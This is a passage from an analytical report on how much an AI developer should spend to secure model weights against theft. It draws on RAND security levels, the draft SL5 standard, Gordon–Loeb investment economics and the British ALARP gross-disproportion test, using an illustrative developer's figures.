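Developers can now work from more detailed lists than RAND's 2024 benchmarks. The new lists build on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, contains 262 controls adapted from the catalogue. They cover 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible and are meant to protect against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. In the illustrative case, introducing them would quickly lower the annual theft probability from 21.3% to 12.4%, but leave the developer with little protection against OC5.

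The most ambitious set of controls comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a preliminary draft in March, aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and to let a company activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and leaves most ordinary high-security controls for later versions.

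Its central idea is a network with no connection to outside networks. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the systems that use the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only cryptographically signed code that has passed testing. Researchers, or AI models that write and run their own experiments, work elsewhere on the isolated network. The buildings have shielding against leaked radio signals and double-door entrances that stop one person from following another in. Only people in the most trusted of five staff categories can enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

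The draft also calls for a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave, to prevent theft even if other controls fail. For example, a link limited to 1.2 megabits per second could not transmit a 10-terabyte model within the two-year exposure period. This limit would hold however skilled the hacker was, though it would not stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the enclave. The limit would also make training across several sites much harder, because large transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

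Several parts of the draft depend on unsolved problems. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. They also say the best available methods for detecting malicious content in training data are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. Current AI chips also have security gaps. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, depends on a separate processor, and commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Developers therefore need to influence chip designs years before they need the hardware.

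An isolated network also suits internal use of a model better than selling access to it. The draft's main use case is a company close to fully automating its AI research, where internal work may be worth more than selling access to customers. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that serving customers at this level would need further research. If the developer in the illustrative case sells access to its model over the internet, it might have to withdraw the product if it chooses SL5.

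NIST is preparing its own overlays, which adapt the general catalogue to particular kinds of system. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) project, which had "Securing AI Systems" in its name until October 2026, covers model weights among other components and plans overlays for five uses, including one for AI developers. So far it has produced a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, so a developer can't yet use it to choose controls for weights. NIST says organisations will not have to adopt the overlays.

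A shared catalogue makes it easier to compare companies, but two developers with the same list of controls can have very different security. SP 800-53 often leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain commands, but the organisation chooses which ones. One developer might apply it to every command that touches the weights, while another applies it only to deleting them. The SL5 draft adds that someone from the most trusted staff category must take part in approving operations on the weights. Without details like these, a count of completed controls is weak evidence about the chance of theft.

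### How far experts disagree

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more security, some slightly less, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about what defences can achieve at all. Their views ranged from the claim that the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker to the claim that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation.

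These views lead to opposite decisions in the illustrative case. If the optimists are right and SL3 already holds OC4 and OC5 to the success probabilities assumed for SL5, the annual theft probability at SL3 would be 0.7%, and the developer could stop there. If the pessimists are right and OC5 operations succeed half the time whatever the developer does, the probability would be 9.6% even at SL5, so no level would meet either limit. An analyst who gives the pessimists more than about a 5% chance of being right, and otherwise accepts the assumed figures, would get a mean theft probability above 1% at SL5.

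Experts also disagreed about particular controls, especially the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most disrupt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to a few dozen or fewer, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. Experts disagreed just as strongly about limits on outgoing data, which supporters thought would be very useful and barely affect legitimate work, but critics called ineffective and harmful to normal use.

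There was strong agreement on two priorities. One was modern, well-run security infrastructure, which makes it easier to install other controls and respond to incidents. The other was confidential computing, in which hardware protects data while a computer is using it. RAND considered confidential computing feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

### Where developers stand

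There is little public evidence of developers' actual security levels. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a personal estimate in May 2025 that most frontier AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought a few might be starting on SL4, while others were much less secure. She also noted that companies do not publish their levels.

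Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggested in July 2026 that most frontier developers might already be taking the lower-level measures for protecting research know-how. They think companies could probably begin on level 3 now, but that the top two levels might require government support. A company may choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

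Neither estimate comes from an audit, and a company that has started work on a level may not have achieved it. With the illustrative case's assumed figures, even a developer that had fully reached SL3 would have an annual theft probability three times the higher of its directors' two limits.

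## Setting the size of the security budget

Higher security levels cost more, so the directors also have to decide how much protection to buy. The standard economic rule is to keep spending until another dollar on security averts only one dollar of expected loss. In the illustrative case, the expected loss from theft is about $3.3 billion a year, but the rule could justify a smaller budget than that, because the last part of a $3.3 billion budget might barely lower the probability of theft.

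Suppose, for illustration, that spending $100 million a year cuts the annual theft probability to half its original value, $200 million cuts it to a third, $300 million to a quarter, and so on.

| Yearly spending (illustrative) | Annual theft probability | Expected yearly loss | Loss averted by the last $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | $3.28 billion | |
| $100 million | 10.7% | $1.64 billion | $1,640 million |
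| $200 million | 7.1% | $1.09 billion | $550 million |
| $300 million | 5.3% | $820 million | $270 million |
| $400 million | 4.3% | $660 million | $160 million |
| $500 million | 3.6% | $550 million | $110 million |
| $600 million | 3.0% | $470 million | $80 million |

The best budget is $500 million if the developer spends in steps of $100 million. If it can spend any amount, the best budget is about $470 million, which leaves a theft probability of 3.7%.

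### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the best-known model of this decision. A company protects a set of information against a single threat. The threat materialises with probability t, an attack succeeds with probability v if the company spends nothing more on security, and a breach costs λ. With L = tλ, the expected loss is vL. If the company spends z, the success probability falls to S(z, v), which Gordon and Loeb call the security breach probability function. The net benefit of spending z is:

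[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The net benefit of security spending is largest where the next dollar reduces the expected loss, S × L, by exactly one dollar. S is the probability that an attack succeeds after the added spending, and v is the probability without it. The illustrative case assumes that some attack is certain each year, so v is 21.3% and L is $15.4 billion, the mean loss per theft.

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about S. Information that no one can breach stays that way, spending nothing changes nothing, and each extra dollar lowers the breach probability by less than the one before, so that it approaches zero without ever reaching it. They then study two families of functions:

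S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how well security spending works. The table above uses the first family, with β = 1 and α = 10 per billion dollars.

For both families, the best budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. The reason is easier to see with a simpler function, S = v × exp(−kz), in which every dollar removes the same share of the remaining probability. The best budget is then ln(kvL)/k. If x = kvL, that budget is ln(x)/x of the expected loss, which peaks at 1/e when x equals e. The fraction is lower if security is less effective than that, because less of it is worth buying, and also if it is more effective, because the company needs less of it.

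In the illustrative case the ceiling is about $1.2 billion a year, but the best budget is often much lower. With β equal to 1, the best budget is at most 25% of the expected loss, and the $470 million in the example is 14%. Spending the full $1.2 billion would not guarantee good security either. In the simpler function, the best budget reaches the ceiling only when the best attainable result is to cut the theft probability to 1/e of its original value. Here that probability would be 7.8%, nearly twice the directors' 4.1% limit.

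In the second family, very vulnerable information can also be so expensive to protect that the best budget is zero. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, spending is worthwhile only if the initial breach probability is between about 10% and 70%. A developer that thinks a top-priority state operation would almost certainly succeed could use this reasoning to justify spending nothing against it. But that conclusion depends on the assumed function. In the first family, more vulnerable information always justifies at least as much spending as less vulnerable information.

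### Where the 37% ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every function that satisfies their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He used a function in which the breach probability falls to zero once spending reaches an amount b:

S = v × (1 − z/b)^k

With k just above 2, the best budget can come close to 50% of the expected loss. If $3.3 billion a year would stop theft completely in the illustrative case, the developer should spend about $1.65 billion. Gordon and Loeb don't allow the probability of theft to reach zero, but Willemson could reshape the end of the curve to meet that condition without changing the best budget. If he also dropped a requirement about the curve's smoothness, k could fall towards 1 and the best budget could approach 100% of the expected loss. The curve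 would then be almost a straight line, so each dollar would reduce the probability by nearly the same amount until theft became impossible, and there would be little reason to stop spending before that point.

Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, review other exceptions to the 37% result. Hausken tested functions without steadily diminishing returns, including a logistic one, in which the first dollars achieve little and later ones much more. The best budget can then exceed 37%, and it can jump suddenly as vulnerability rises. Baryshnikov traced the 37% result to a property called log-convexity, which means that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining probability than the one before. A cap on outgoing data could easily lack this property, because a cap that still lets the whole weight file out during the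 exposure period may achieve little, while a slightly stricter one blocks that route. Krutilla and colleagues also cite Farrow and Szanton's conclusion that the right function is an empirical question, but no one has measured it for weight theft.

These functions also take the attacker's behaviour as given. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that the defender's best budget can be as high as the full potential loss from a breach. It also finds that the Gordon–Loeb budget is too small for a wide range of initial vulnerabilities.

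Gordon and Loeb say their model is not intended for national or public assets, or for losses that could be catastrophic, and this is the most serious problem with applying it to weight theft. The model assumes a company that cares only about average outcomes, but people facing a catastrophic loss would rather pay its expected value for certain than take the gamble. A more cautious company should spend more, by an amount the model doesn't determine. In the illustrative case, most of the $3.3 billion comes from thefts that cost more than $100 billion, which the model may not cover. The $1.2 billion ceiling is useful for checking a budget based on ordinary commercial losses, but it isn't a good reason to refuse a larger budget.

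### Losses that fall on outsiders

The $3.3 billion includes harm to everyone. If the developer bears only a fifth of it, its own expected loss is about $0.66 billion a year and its Gordon–Loeb ceiling is about $0.24 billion. With the function in the first table, it would spend about $160 million and accept a theft probability of 8.3%. Spending about $320 million more would avert about $700 million of expected loss, but most of the benefit would go to other people.

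Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an external cost. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) added this cost to the model and found that it raises the best budget for society by at most 37% of the expected external loss. That is about $0.97 billion here, which brings the total back to $1.2 billion. According to Krutilla and colleagues, the ceiling on the best budget for society exceeds the company's entire expected loss once external harm is more than 172% of that loss. External harm is 400% of the company's loss in the illustrative case, so a developer that spent the full $1.2 billion would spend almost twice what it expects to lose from theft.

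Even competent companies can underspend in this way. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls it "rational underinvestment". Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on weight security, adds in the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies compete so intensely that a company falls behind if it spends heavily on security and its rivals don't.

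A government could make developers liable for the harm their stolen models cause. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models companies whose security spending is hidden from their clients. The companies spend too little, and a regulator can correct this equally well by shifting the cost of attacks from clients to companies or by setting a minimum level of security.

The two remedies are less likely to be equivalent for weight theft. Victims would have to show that an attacker used the stolen copy, which may be impossible if a foreign intelligence service has it. The developer may also be unable to pay. Suppose it is liable for all harm but would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion. Its average cost per theft would be about $4.2 billion, compared with an average total loss of $15.4 billion. Even perfect enforcement would raise its share of the expected loss only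 from 20% to about 28%.

Insurance could help a developer pay larger claims, and an insurer might charge less for better security. But an insurer covers only losses that its customer would otherwise bear, so unless the developer is liable for harm to outsiders, the insurer has no reason to include that harm in the premium. Companies can also buy insurance instead of security. Krutilla and colleagues describe a model by Mazzoccoli and Naldi in which companies receive premium discounts for security spending. In some cases a company does best to buy only insurance, and when a mix is best, it spends significantly more on the premium than on security.

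A minimum security standard doesn't depend on tracing a theft or on the developer's ability to pay. It also reduces the competitive penalty that Nevo describes, at least among companies under the same regulator. However, the regulator needs the same uncertain estimates of cost and loss to decide how strict the standard should be. Governments can also pay for some of the protection. Nevo proposes government-owned secure data centres that companies would help to operate.

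### Why security comes in lumps

The marginal rule works best when a developer can buy security in small amounts, each with some effect. This often isn't possible when attackers have several routes to the weights. Suppose OC4 attackers can steal the weights equally easily through the network or through an employee, and that cutting their success probability on either route from 10% to 1% costs $200 million a year. Protecting only one route averts no loss, because attackers will use the other. Protecting both costs $400 million and averts about $1.4 billion of expected loss, but a manager who assessed each control separately would reject both.

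Fixed costs have a similar effect. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company already has basic security and can add to it without a large initial expense. If the company must first pay a fixed cost, the ceiling rises by that amount. In the illustrative case, a secure building that costs $500 million a year would raise the ceiling from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, though the building might not be worth its cost.

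The secure buildings and specialised hardware that Thiergart and colleagues propose take years to prepare, so a developer that waits until it has a dangerous model may be unable to get them within the two-year exposure period, whatever its budget. To have them in time, it would have to spend the money before it knew whether it would need the protection.

Such assets can also protect later models, which strengthens the case for buying them. Krutilla and colleagues extend the Gordon–Loeb model to equipment that lasts for several years. Its yearly cost is only depreciation plus the return the money could have earned elsewhere. If these are 20% and 10% of the equipment's value, and the amounts in the first table are read as the value of equipment held, the developer should hold about $950 million of equipment. This would cost about $285 million a year and reduce the theft probability to 2.0%.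 The calculation assumes the developer will have models worth protecting for many years.

Slower research may be the largest cost. RAND says that SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than lower levels. At SL5, staff are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. If a developer's research is worth $10 billion a year and security controls slow it by 10%, the developer loses $1 billion a year that does not appear in the security department's accounts. Some of that loss might be a gain for competitors rather than a loss to society, but the developer would still count all of it as a cost.

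RAND thinks restricted software interfaces could reduce these costs significantly by letting staff work with a model without being able to copy its weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage disputes that protection against states would slow AI research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts that such protection is very hard, but thinks weights are well suited to it.

### What the highest level might cost

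RAND reports that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next. Nevo estimates that building full-scale facilities for SL5, the highest level, would take "tens of billions in funding". That estimate doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centres, some of which companies would build anyway. A security budget should include only what SL5 adds to the amount companies would already spend.

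The budget each developer needs also depends on how many share the facilities. If the facilities cost $30 billion and lasted ten years, they would cost $3 billion a year before interest, nearly the entire expected loss in the illustrative case. Five developers sharing that cost equally would each pay $0.6 billion a year.

### Lowest total cost or cheapest way to meet a limit

Security has to be bought in large increments, so the developer has to compare whole packages of measures. The costs below are invented and include the cost of lost research. The theft probabilities are the ones assumed earlier for each security level.

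| Security (illustrative) | Yearly cost | Annual theft probability | Expected loss | Total cost to everyone | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | None | 21.3% | $3.28 billion | $3.28 billion | $0.66 billion |
| SL3 | $0.1 billion | 12.4% | $1.90 billion | $2.00 billion | $0.48 billion |
| SL4 | $0.6 billion | 3.5% | $0.54 billion | $1.14 billion | $0.71 billion |
| SL5 | $2.0 billion | 0.5% | $0.08 billion | $2.08 billion | $2.02 billion |

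A developer that considered only its own costs would choose SL3. When harm to everyone is counted, SL4 has the lowest total cost, and it is also the cheapest level that meets the 4.1% limit. The two methods lead to different levels under the directors' 1% limit on theft, which only SL5 meets. Moving from SL4 to SL5 costs another $1.4 billion a year and averts only about $0.46 billion of expected loss, so the directors would need a reason other than expected loss to require SL5.

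The developer could first look for a cheaper package, such as SL4 with just enough extra controls against OC5 operations to meet the 1% limit. If the extra controls cost $0.7 billion a year, the developer would save $0.7 billion compared with full SL5.

The methods can also give different answers when a limit is too loose. If the only limit were 15%, SL3 would be the cheapest level to meet it, but moving up to SL4 would still save society $0.86 billion a year. A developer that stops once it meets a limit can therefore spend too little.

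Which package has the lowest total cost also depends heavily on the estimate of rare losses. If the 90th percentile loss is $10 billion instead of $20 billion, SL3 has the lowest total cost, and if it is $40 billion, SL5 does. The 1% limit avoids this problem, but it depends on the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe, which is equally uncertain.

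## Deciding which controls are required by the test of gross disproportion

British safety law requires a company to keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Engineers and lawyers call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Suppose the developer in the illustrative case has added enough controls to SL4 to bring its annual theft probability down to 1%, the directors' limit. Under ALARP, it would still have to add another control if that control would prevent half of the remaining thefts at low cost.

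### From a coal mine to a general duty

The test comes from a case about a road inside a coal mine. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable", according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr.

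In 1949 the Court of Appeal decided what those words meant. Lord Justice Asquith held that they required less than everything physically possible. The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse a precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

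The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gave employers a general duty to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under Section 40, a defendant accused of breaching such a duty has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In 1975, an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what they could practicably do because the duty required it (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975*).

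The burden of proof would matter a great deal for weight theft, because the evidence is often too weak to prove a case either way. The developer could refuse most controls if a regulator had to show that they were worth their cost, but would have to adopt most of them if the developer had to show that they were not. The developer also knows far more than a regulator about what a control would cost.

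### Three regions of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the Act. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three regions, a scheme HSE first published for nuclear power stations in 1988. The last column of the table applies this scheme to the illustrative case.

| Region | What HSE expects | Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | Annual theft probability (illustrative) |
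|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1% |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Take every further measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate | Between the two limits | 0.01% to 1% |
| Broadly acceptable | Usually nothing more, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains | Below 1 in a million | Below 0.01% |

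The 1% comes from the directors' limit of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly probability of a catastrophe, and the 0.01% comes from a stricter figure of 1 in a million. The last two columns measure different things, because HSE's figures are for one person's risk of death. For workers, HSE sets the upper boundary at 1 in 1,000.

For accidents that kill many people, HSE has a separate guideline, which proposes that a single industrial site should have at most a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills at least 50. The figure comes from studies of the chemical and fuel plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. If the permitted frequency fell tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, the limit for 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times stricter than the directors' limit.

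HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if society will live with it for the sake of its benefits, as long as someone is controlling it properly. Cost is generally no defence in the unacceptable region, so a developer at SL4 in the illustrative case, with an annual theft probability of 3.5%, could not argue that further security was too expensive. It would have to meet the limit in some other way or stop. In the tolerable region, the developer may continue but has to consider every further control. HSE says its upper limits rarely matter in practice because most British industries do much better.

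### How much disproportion is gross

To apply the test, an analyst divides a control's cost by its benefit. The company must adopt the control unless the result is greater than the disproportion factor. With a factor of 1, this is ordinary cost–benefit analysis, while a larger factor favours safety by requiring some controls that cost more than their benefit.

Neither the courts nor HSE has produced a formula for the factor. HSE's guidance on cost–benefit analysis cites the factors that HSE proposed to the 1987 inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station. These were 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* calls a factor above 10 "unlikely" even for an explosion that kills 20 people. Slides by UKOPA (2006), the association of British pipeline operators, suggest that the factor is rarely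 above about 30.

In HSE's worked example, a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, and the plant will operate for 25 years. HSE values preventing each death at about £1.3 million, in 2003 prices, and each injury at less. Multiplying the casualties by these values, the yearly probability and the 25 years gives a benefit of £9,283 from eliminating the risk. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate it. This sum is small for an explosion that would kill 20 people because the explosion would probably never happen.

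The value for preventing a death reflects what people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, and is not a price on anyone's life. HSE explains that a figure of £1 million means an average person would pay about £10 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

### Working the illustrative case

At a mean loss of $15.4 billion per theft, a control that cuts the annual probability of theft from 1% to 0.5% reduces the expected loss by about $77 million a year.

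| Yearly cost of the control (illustrative) | Cost ÷ benefit | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.3 | May refuse | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| $300 million | 3.9 | May refuse | May refuse | Must adopt |
| $1 billion | 13 | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |

The Sizewell figures suggest a factor near 10, since theft endangers the public and a probability of 1% is at the top of the tolerable region. The developer in the last section saved $0.7 billion a year by adding selected controls to SL4 instead of moving to full SL5. Full SL5 would roughly halve its remaining risk, at a cost a little under 10 times the benefit. Because this ratio is below the factor of 10, the developer would have to spend the $0.7 billion.

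Each further halving of the probability averts half as much loss as the one before. A control that cut the probability from 0.5% to 0.25% would avert about $39 million a year, so with a factor of 10, the developer would have to pay up to about $390 million for it. A regulator might also lower the factor as the risk falls. With a factor of 3, the developer would have to pay up to about $116 million.

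The result also depends on the starting point, because HSE compares each option with the present situation. If the developer were still at its original 21.3%, moving directly to SL5 would cost $2.0 billion a year and avert $3.2 billion, a ratio of 0.6. HSE expects a company to choose the option with the lowest remaining risk among those whose costs are not grossly disproportionate, and will not accept a less protected option because it is much cheaper. A developer that had done nothing would therefore have to go straight to SL5 even with a factor of 1, while one that had already reached 1% could refuse the final step to SL5 if the factor were 3.

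An analyst can reduce this problem by also removing each control from the proposed package in turn and calculating how much the risk would rise. This identifies any expensive control that adds little protection and passes the test only because the rest of the package is cheap. It also works for the earlier case of two equally good routes to the weights. Once both routes are protected, removing either control would bring back most of the risk, so the analyst would keep both controls.

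### Which harms count

The $77 million includes financial damage to companies and governments, which British safety law might not count. HSE's guidance for inspectors limits the assessment to the risks that the relevant legislation covers. Under the 1974 Act these are risks to health, safety and welfare, and some other regulations also cover harm to the environment.

If only deaths counted, the test could give a different answer. The control in the example halves the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If every catastrophe killed 1,000 people, it would prevent an average of 0.05 deaths a year. At an assumed value of $10 million per death, the benefit would be $0.5 million, and a control that cost $100 million would have a ratio of cost to benefit of 200. If every catastrophe killed a million people, the benefit would be $500 million and the ratio 0.2. With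 a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to buy the control if the average catastrophe killed more than 20,000 people.

A law that applied the test to model weights would therefore have to specify which harms count. HSE also thinks the judgement should reflect that the public is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. That would be a reason to choose a larger disproportion factor for weight theft.

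HSE subtracts the company's own savings from the cost of a control instead of counting them with the benefits to other people, so the disproportion factor does not multiply them. If the developer bears a fifth of the loss from a theft, about $15 million of the $77 million is its own saving. The net cost of the $300 million control is then $285 million, the benefit to others is about $62 million, and the ratio rises from 3.9 to 4.6.

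### Whether lost research time is a cost

Lost research time would probably count as a cost, because HSE includes productivity losses that result directly from a safety measure, such as a guard that makes a machine less efficient. In the earlier example of research worth $10 billion a year, the developer could refuse a control that slowed its work by 10%, even with a disproportion factor of 10. With a factor of 3, it would have to adopt a control that slowed its work by 2%, which would cost $200 million.

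Only the developer can measure how much a control slows its research, and it has a reason to exaggerate. HSE expects companies to justify the costs they claim and to leave out the cost of anything more elaborate than the measure needs. A regulator could ask a developer to try a control on one research team and compare how many experiments the team completes before and after.

HSE also distinguishes lost production from postponed production. Oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform is still there afterwards, so the operator can count little more than the interest on the delayed income as a cost. A month without research would cost the developer about $830 million if it never recovered the work. If it did the same work a year later, and could have earned 10% on the money in the meantime, the cost would be about $80 million. An AI company could plausibly reply that its research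 loses value quickly because rivals are working on the same problems, but it would need evidence of how quickly. It would also have to show that it couldn't install the control during maintenance or between training runs.

HSE counts only costs to the company, so the developer could not include the inconvenience to customers who wait longer for a better model. HSE also ignores whether a company can afford a measure, so that all companies face the same standard. A start-up with a model as dangerous as a large company's could not ask for weaker security on the grounds that it had less money.

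### Established good practice

Companies rarely have to do these calculations for everyday hazards, because HSE usually compares what a company does with relevant good practice, meaning measures that HSE already accepts as reducing a risk far enough. HSE assumes that whoever established the practice has already balanced its cost against the risk. A company can't use a cost–benefit analysis to avoid good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective.

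Requiring good practice as a minimum would simplify the regulation of weight security, because nobody would have to estimate the probability of theft to decide whether a developer needs multifactor authentication. RAND's 262 controls for SL3 are an obvious candidate for good practice. If a regulator accepted them, developers would have to adopt all the relevant ones, and would use the disproportion test mainly for controls at SL4 and SL5. The draft SL5 standard is less suitable for now because parts of it depend on unsolved problems.

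What most companies do is not necessarily good practice. HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may fail the test, and that accepted practice can become outdated when new technology makes a higher standard reasonably practicable. Even if every frontier developer stayed at SL3, that would not prove SL3 was enough.

Good practice can also differ between new and existing sites. HSE accepts that an old plant may run at a higher risk than a new one because adding a measure later costs more and the plant has fewer years left to benefit from it. A developer might reasonably decline to rebuild an old data centre to add shielding that stops radio signals leaking out, but have to include that shielding in a new one.

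### Four disputed controls

RAND's experts disagreed about the cost and effectiveness of several controls. The following table illustrates a favourable and an unfavourable view of each control with invented figures, which do not come from RAND. In every row, the developer starts from an annual theft probability of 1%.

| Control (illustrative) | Favourable view: yearly cost and new theft probability | Cost ÷ benefit | Unfavourable view: yearly cost and new theft probability | Cost ÷ benefit |
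|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the rate of outgoing data | $20 million, 0.6% | 0.3 | $200 million, 0.95% | 26 |
| Weight access for only a few dozen people | $50 million, 0.7% | 1.1 | $500 million, 0.8% | 16 |
| Confidential computing | $50 million, 0.7% | 1.1 | $200 million, 0.8% | 6.5 |
| Isolated storage for copies not in use | $5 million, 0.95% | 0.6 | $10 million, 0.98% | 3.2 |
| Isolated storage for all copies | $1 billion, 0.6% | 16 | $3 billion, 0.7% | 65 |

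With a factor of 10, the developer must adopt a limit on outgoing data if the supporters are right, and may refuse it if the critics are. The burden of proof favours the supporters, because the developer has to justify the figures it uses to refuse a control. Applying the limit for a month and counting how much legitimate work it blocks would help the developer estimate the cost. It would be harder to test how many thieves the limit would stop.

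The same reasoning applies to cutting the number of people with access. A developer that claimed a cost of $500 million would have to explain why the restricted interfaces that RAND favours wouldn't reduce that cost.

Confidential computing passes with a factor of 10 on both views, but RAND considered it not ready for production in mid-2024. The law can't require a developer to install something that doesn't yet work. The developer would have to check regularly whether the technology had become ready.

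A company should consider isolated storage separately for different copies of its model. HSE asks companies that reject a measure for a whole system to still consider it for locations where the risk is high or the cost is low. Old models and backups are cheap to isolate because nobody is using them. Isolating every copy would be far more expensive, since RAND assumes that customers need a frontier model to be available online. HSE also accepts that it can't reject a design if the business has no other way to achieve its essential purpose, though it expects such cases to be rare. A company that sells online access to its model might make this argument, but one that uses its model only for internal research could not.

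### Vagueness and the British nuclear review

Critics object that nobody can know in advance how much disproportion a regulator will consider gross. A developer planning a data centre needs to know whether the factor will be 3 or 10, because the difference could change its security budget by hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Britain's nuclear industry has complained about this for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the government set up to review nuclear regulation, found that the interpretation of "reasonably practicable" encouraged a risk-averse culture and added cost and delay. The Nuclear Industry Association's *A challenge to the whole industry* quotes the taskforce describing 50 years of regulation as a "one-way ratchet" that led to "gold-plated" solutions.

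The taskforce's chair published its final report that November, Fingleton (2025), *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it recommends new regulations under the 1974 Act to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. The firm also quotes the criticism, from a judgment in *Quantum v Baker*, that the gross disproportion test is "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. The government says it is taking forward all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 (Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*).

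HSE, by contrast, is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of its own three-region framework (HSE, 2025). Anyone who wants to copy the British test for AI should therefore expect that Britain may soon apply a weaker version, at least to nuclear power. In the illustrative case, a factor close to 1 would let the developer refuse even the $100 million control.

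Another response to vagueness is to keep the test and explain it better. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* sets out one overarching and nine supporting principles, developed with the nuclear industry and its regulators. For weight security, a regulator could publish a disproportion factor for each range of theft probability, such as 10 between 0.3% and 1%, and 3 below that. Developers could then plan ahead, though some would try to get their estimates just below 0.3%.

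Leaving some discretion makes sense because a fixed factor would treat a developer with strong evidence the same as one that was guessing. HSE prefers to look at all the circumstances, including the factors others have applied to similar hazards. That approach works better in industries with decades of past decisions than it would for weight theft, which has no past decisions to draw on.

### Unreliable probabilities and catastrophic losses

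The benefit of a control depends on the probability of theft and the loss from it, and experts disagree widely about both. The earlier estimates of mean loss range from $5 billion to $63 billion per theft. At the lowest estimate, the $300 million control would have a cost-to-benefit ratio of 12, so the developer could refuse it even with a disproportion factor of 10. At the highest, the ratio would be just under 1, and the control would pass an ordinary cost–benefit analysis.

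HSE deals with this by counting uncertainty against refusing a measure. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3, the ratio must be more than 3 times the disproportion factor to be a convincing reason for refusal. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer could confidently refuse the control only if the ratio were above 9, meaning the control cost more than about $690 million a year.

If the developer had to combine the highest plausible loss, $63 billion, with the largest factor, 10, it could refuse the control only if it cost more than about $3.2 billion a year. HSE says the bias towards safety already compensates to some extent for imprecise estimates, so this combination would count much of the same uncertainty twice. A better approach is to calculate the ratio from the mean loss, then check whether any reasonable alternative would reverse the decision.

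The test of gross disproportion limits how much a developer must spend to prevent even catastrophic losses, as long as the mean loss is finite. At an annual theft probability of 1%, the expected loss is $154 million a year, so a disproportion factor of 10 could never require spending more than $1.54 billion a year, even on a control that made theft impossible. But if losses follow the power law described earlier, whose mean is infinite, the test would require every control that lowers the probability of theft, whatever its price, unless the analyst set a maximum loss.

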